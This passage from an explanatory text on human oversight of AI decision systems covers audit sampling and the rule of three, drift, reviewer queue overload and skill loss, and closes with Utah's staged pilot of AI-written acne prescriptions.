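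Green's criticism therefore applies most strongly where nobody measures what the overseers do, and less strongly to designs that have passed a test, such as having people label the cases on which an AI is least confident. His remedy allows human oversight, provided that somebody tests the oversight first.

### Auditing cases that no person saw

The service should draw a random audit sample from the cases that the AI kept and give it to people who can't see the AI's label.

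Suppose the auditors check 300 cases and find no errors. If the true error rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the service can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. In general, after n checks without an error, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Errors found | Cases audited | Error rate is below, with 95% confidence |
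|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3% |
| 0 | 300 | 1% |
| 1 | 300 | 1.6% |
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% |

The rule assumes that the auditors recognise every error. If they recognise only 60%, finding no errors in a sample of 300 shows only that the error rate is below about 1.7%.

Auditing for rare errors requires much larger samples. The earlier illustrative threshold for clearing mammograms unread was about 7 cancers in 10,000. To show that a group of mammograms meets it, a screening programme would need to audit about 4,300 of them and find no cancers. It would also have to wait for interval cancers to appear, because an auditor may miss the same tumour as the AI.

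A low overall error rate can hide a serious problem in a small group. If 1% of statements are about vaccines, a random sample of 300 will contain about three of them. The service should sample such groups separately and more heavily.

### Why delegated cases mislead

A service can underestimate the AI's accuracy if it monitors the AI using only the human labels on delegated cases, which it may do because it already has those labels. In the earlier worked example, the AI's accuracy would appear to be 60%, its rate on the 200 statements it handed over, when it was 90.4% on all 1,000.

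The team's accuracy on delegated statements can also stay the same while the AI gets worse. Suppose a new phrase becomes common in political speeches and the AI confidently misreads it, so that its errors on the statements it keeps rise from 16 to 56. The team's total errors rise from 66 to 106, but its accuracy on the delegated statements is still 60%, so a dashboard that tracks only those statements would not show the decline.

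Random audits correct this if the service gives each audited case the right weight. Over ten days the AI keeps 8,000 statements. If the service audits a random 5% of them, or 400, and finds 8 errors, each error represents 20, which suggests about 160 errors among the 8,000. Combining this estimate with the results for the delegated statements gives the correct accuracy of 90.4%. With only 8 errors found, the true number of errors among the statements the AI kept could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 315.

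Retraining on delegated cases has similar problems. If 70% of all statements are true but only half of the delegated ones are, a model retrained only on the delegated statements will learn to label too many statements false. It will also get no correction on its high-confidence errors, because the AI doesn't delegate those statements. Adding the kept statements with the AI's own labels makes this worse, since the model is then trained to repeat its mistakes.

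The labels that the approver skips in an approver model and the agreed labels in a tie-breaker design also need audits. Sometimes even an audit can't determine the correct label. For example, a lender can't find out whether applicants it refused would have repaid, unless it randomly approves a few applicants it would otherwise refuse.

### Drift and overload

An AI's accuracy can change because its maker updates the model or because the incoming cases change. To find out which, a service can regularly run a fixed set of old cases through the model, as well as auditing new ones. The model has changed if accuracy falls on the old cases, and the incoming cases have changed if it falls only in the audits.

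Day-to-day use may not reveal that a model performs poorly. Sánchez discusses a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hospitals were already using when outside researchers tested it. They measured its discrimination, or how well it separated patients who developed sepsis from those who did not, at 0.63, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. A doctor can notice one implausible warning, but someone has to check the scores across many patients to see that they generally have little value.

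People's accuracy drifts too, as the research on tired radiologists showed. A service can track this by mixing cases with known labels into each checker's queue.

The queue can also fail. Suppose the checkers can handle 220 statements a day and the AI sends them 200. In the simplest queueing model, with a single server and random arrivals, a statement takes an average of 1/(220 − 200) = 0.05 working days from arrival to completed check, or 24 minutes of an eight-hour day. At 215 statements a day, only 7.5% more, the average rises to 96 minutes. If an election raises the number to 300, the backlog grows by 80 statements every day.

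Under that pressure, checkers hurry or managers lower the AI's threshold, and either response changes the error rate without anyone having decided to change it. It is better for the service to write down beforehand what it will do when the queue is full. It could leave some statements unlabelled, send people only the statements where their review helps most, or lower the threshold for a fixed period and audit more.

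### Loss of skill and the fallback

Working with an AI may also erode the skills people need when they work without it. The clearest evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In a randomised trial with 685 patients that Sánchez reviews, an AI that marks suspicious spots raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. In a different study, the share found in colonoscopies done without AI fell from 28.4% before the clinics introduced it to 22.4% afterwards.

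The second study compared two periods and had no control group, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. If the loss is real, a clinic might still find more adenomas overall while the AI is running, but the risk falls on patients examined without it. Regular sessions without AI would preserve some practice and let the clinic measure unaided performance.

A service may have to withdraw its AI because of a serious error, a court order or a supplier's bankruptcy. The fact-checking service that hands 200 of 1,000 statements a day to people would then need five times as many human labels. In MASAI, the control group needed 79% more readings than the AI group, so a screening programme that had reduced its staff to match the AI's savings couldn't return to double reading at once. A second AI can take over faster than new staff can, but it may make the same errors as the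 first. The fallback plan therefore has to include a list of what the service will postpone or stop doing.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

In October 2026 Utah approved a pilot that moves between designs in stages. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes it as the first to let an AI write initial prescriptions. Patients scan their faces with an app from Nolla Health and answer questions about their medical history. The AI scores their acne and picks a treatment from a short list of creams and gels.

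The rules come mainly from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, and the patient numbers from HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026):

| Stage | Patients | What physicians do | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two approve each prescription before it goes to a pharmacy | Approver model |
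| 2 | Next 400 | Review every prescription afterwards, each week | AI decides first, with a full audit |
| 3 | All later ones | Review at least 10% of prescriptions each month | AI decides first, with an audit sample |

Accounts of the review timing differ. KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* reports daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third.

At every stage, the AI must pass certain patients to a physician. These "hard stops" include pregnancy, severe acne and being under 18. According to KDXU, the AI also refers patients when its confidence is too low.

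In the first stage, a physician can stop a wrong prescription before the patient uses it. In the second stage, she still sees every prescription, but a patient may already have used the wrong cream for several days. This is tolerable because the likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, but the same design would be a poor choice for heart medication.

To advance, Nolla must show at least 95% agreement between the AI and the physicians, and the AI must not have missed a single hard stop. Meeting these conditions after 100 patients is weaker evidence than it seems. If physicians agree with 95 of 100 prescriptions, the true agreement rate could plausibly be from 89% to 98%. If 10 of the patients should have triggered a hard stop and the AI caught them all, it could still miss as many as one in four. The office refers to "hundreds of cases", which would help, but the number of patients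 who meet a hard stop matters most. Agreement is also an imperfect measure of accuracy, because the physicians see the AI's choice before they judge it.

Utah tightened a similar rule in Doctronic's pilot. The AI could originally advance after 250 prescriptions of any kind, so it could have advanced for rarely prescribed drugs because of its record with common ones. Each group of medications now needs its own 250 prescriptions. By the rule of three, a group with no errors in 250 prescriptions has an error rate below 1.2%, with 95% confidence.

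The 10% sample in the third stage will catch frequent errors but may miss rare ones for a while. If the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions in a month and 10 are wrong, the sample has a 35% chance of containing none of the 10. Physicians must also review every report of harm, but such reports won't reveal a cream that doesn't work.

Each prescription goes out under a supervising physician's licence number, even when no person wrote or read it. That looks like a moral crumple zone. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) explains that the state has agreed not to enforce certain professional rules against the company and some of its clinicians, but that this doesn't shield them from liability. A physician could therefore face a claim over a prescription that fell outside the 10% sample. The record does identify the AI as the prescription's origin,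 so the physician's number need not be mistaken for evidence that she reviewed it.

The company also carries much of the responsibility. *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the Utah office's contract with the two Nolla companies, makes Nolla fully responsible for monitoring the system and forbids it to exclude liability for physical harm in its terms of service. Nolla must also insure against the AI's errors or self-insure. Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, had criticised Doctronic's contract as unclear on Doctronic's accountability for injuries.

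The pilot also requires Nolla to report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and the system then returns to full human review. At 1,000 prescriptions a month, physicians in the third stage might be reviewing 100. After a severe event they would have to review all 1,000, which would mean 2,000 reviews if two physicians again had to approve each one. Nolla therefore needs to keep enough physicians available for full review even in months when it has little work for them.
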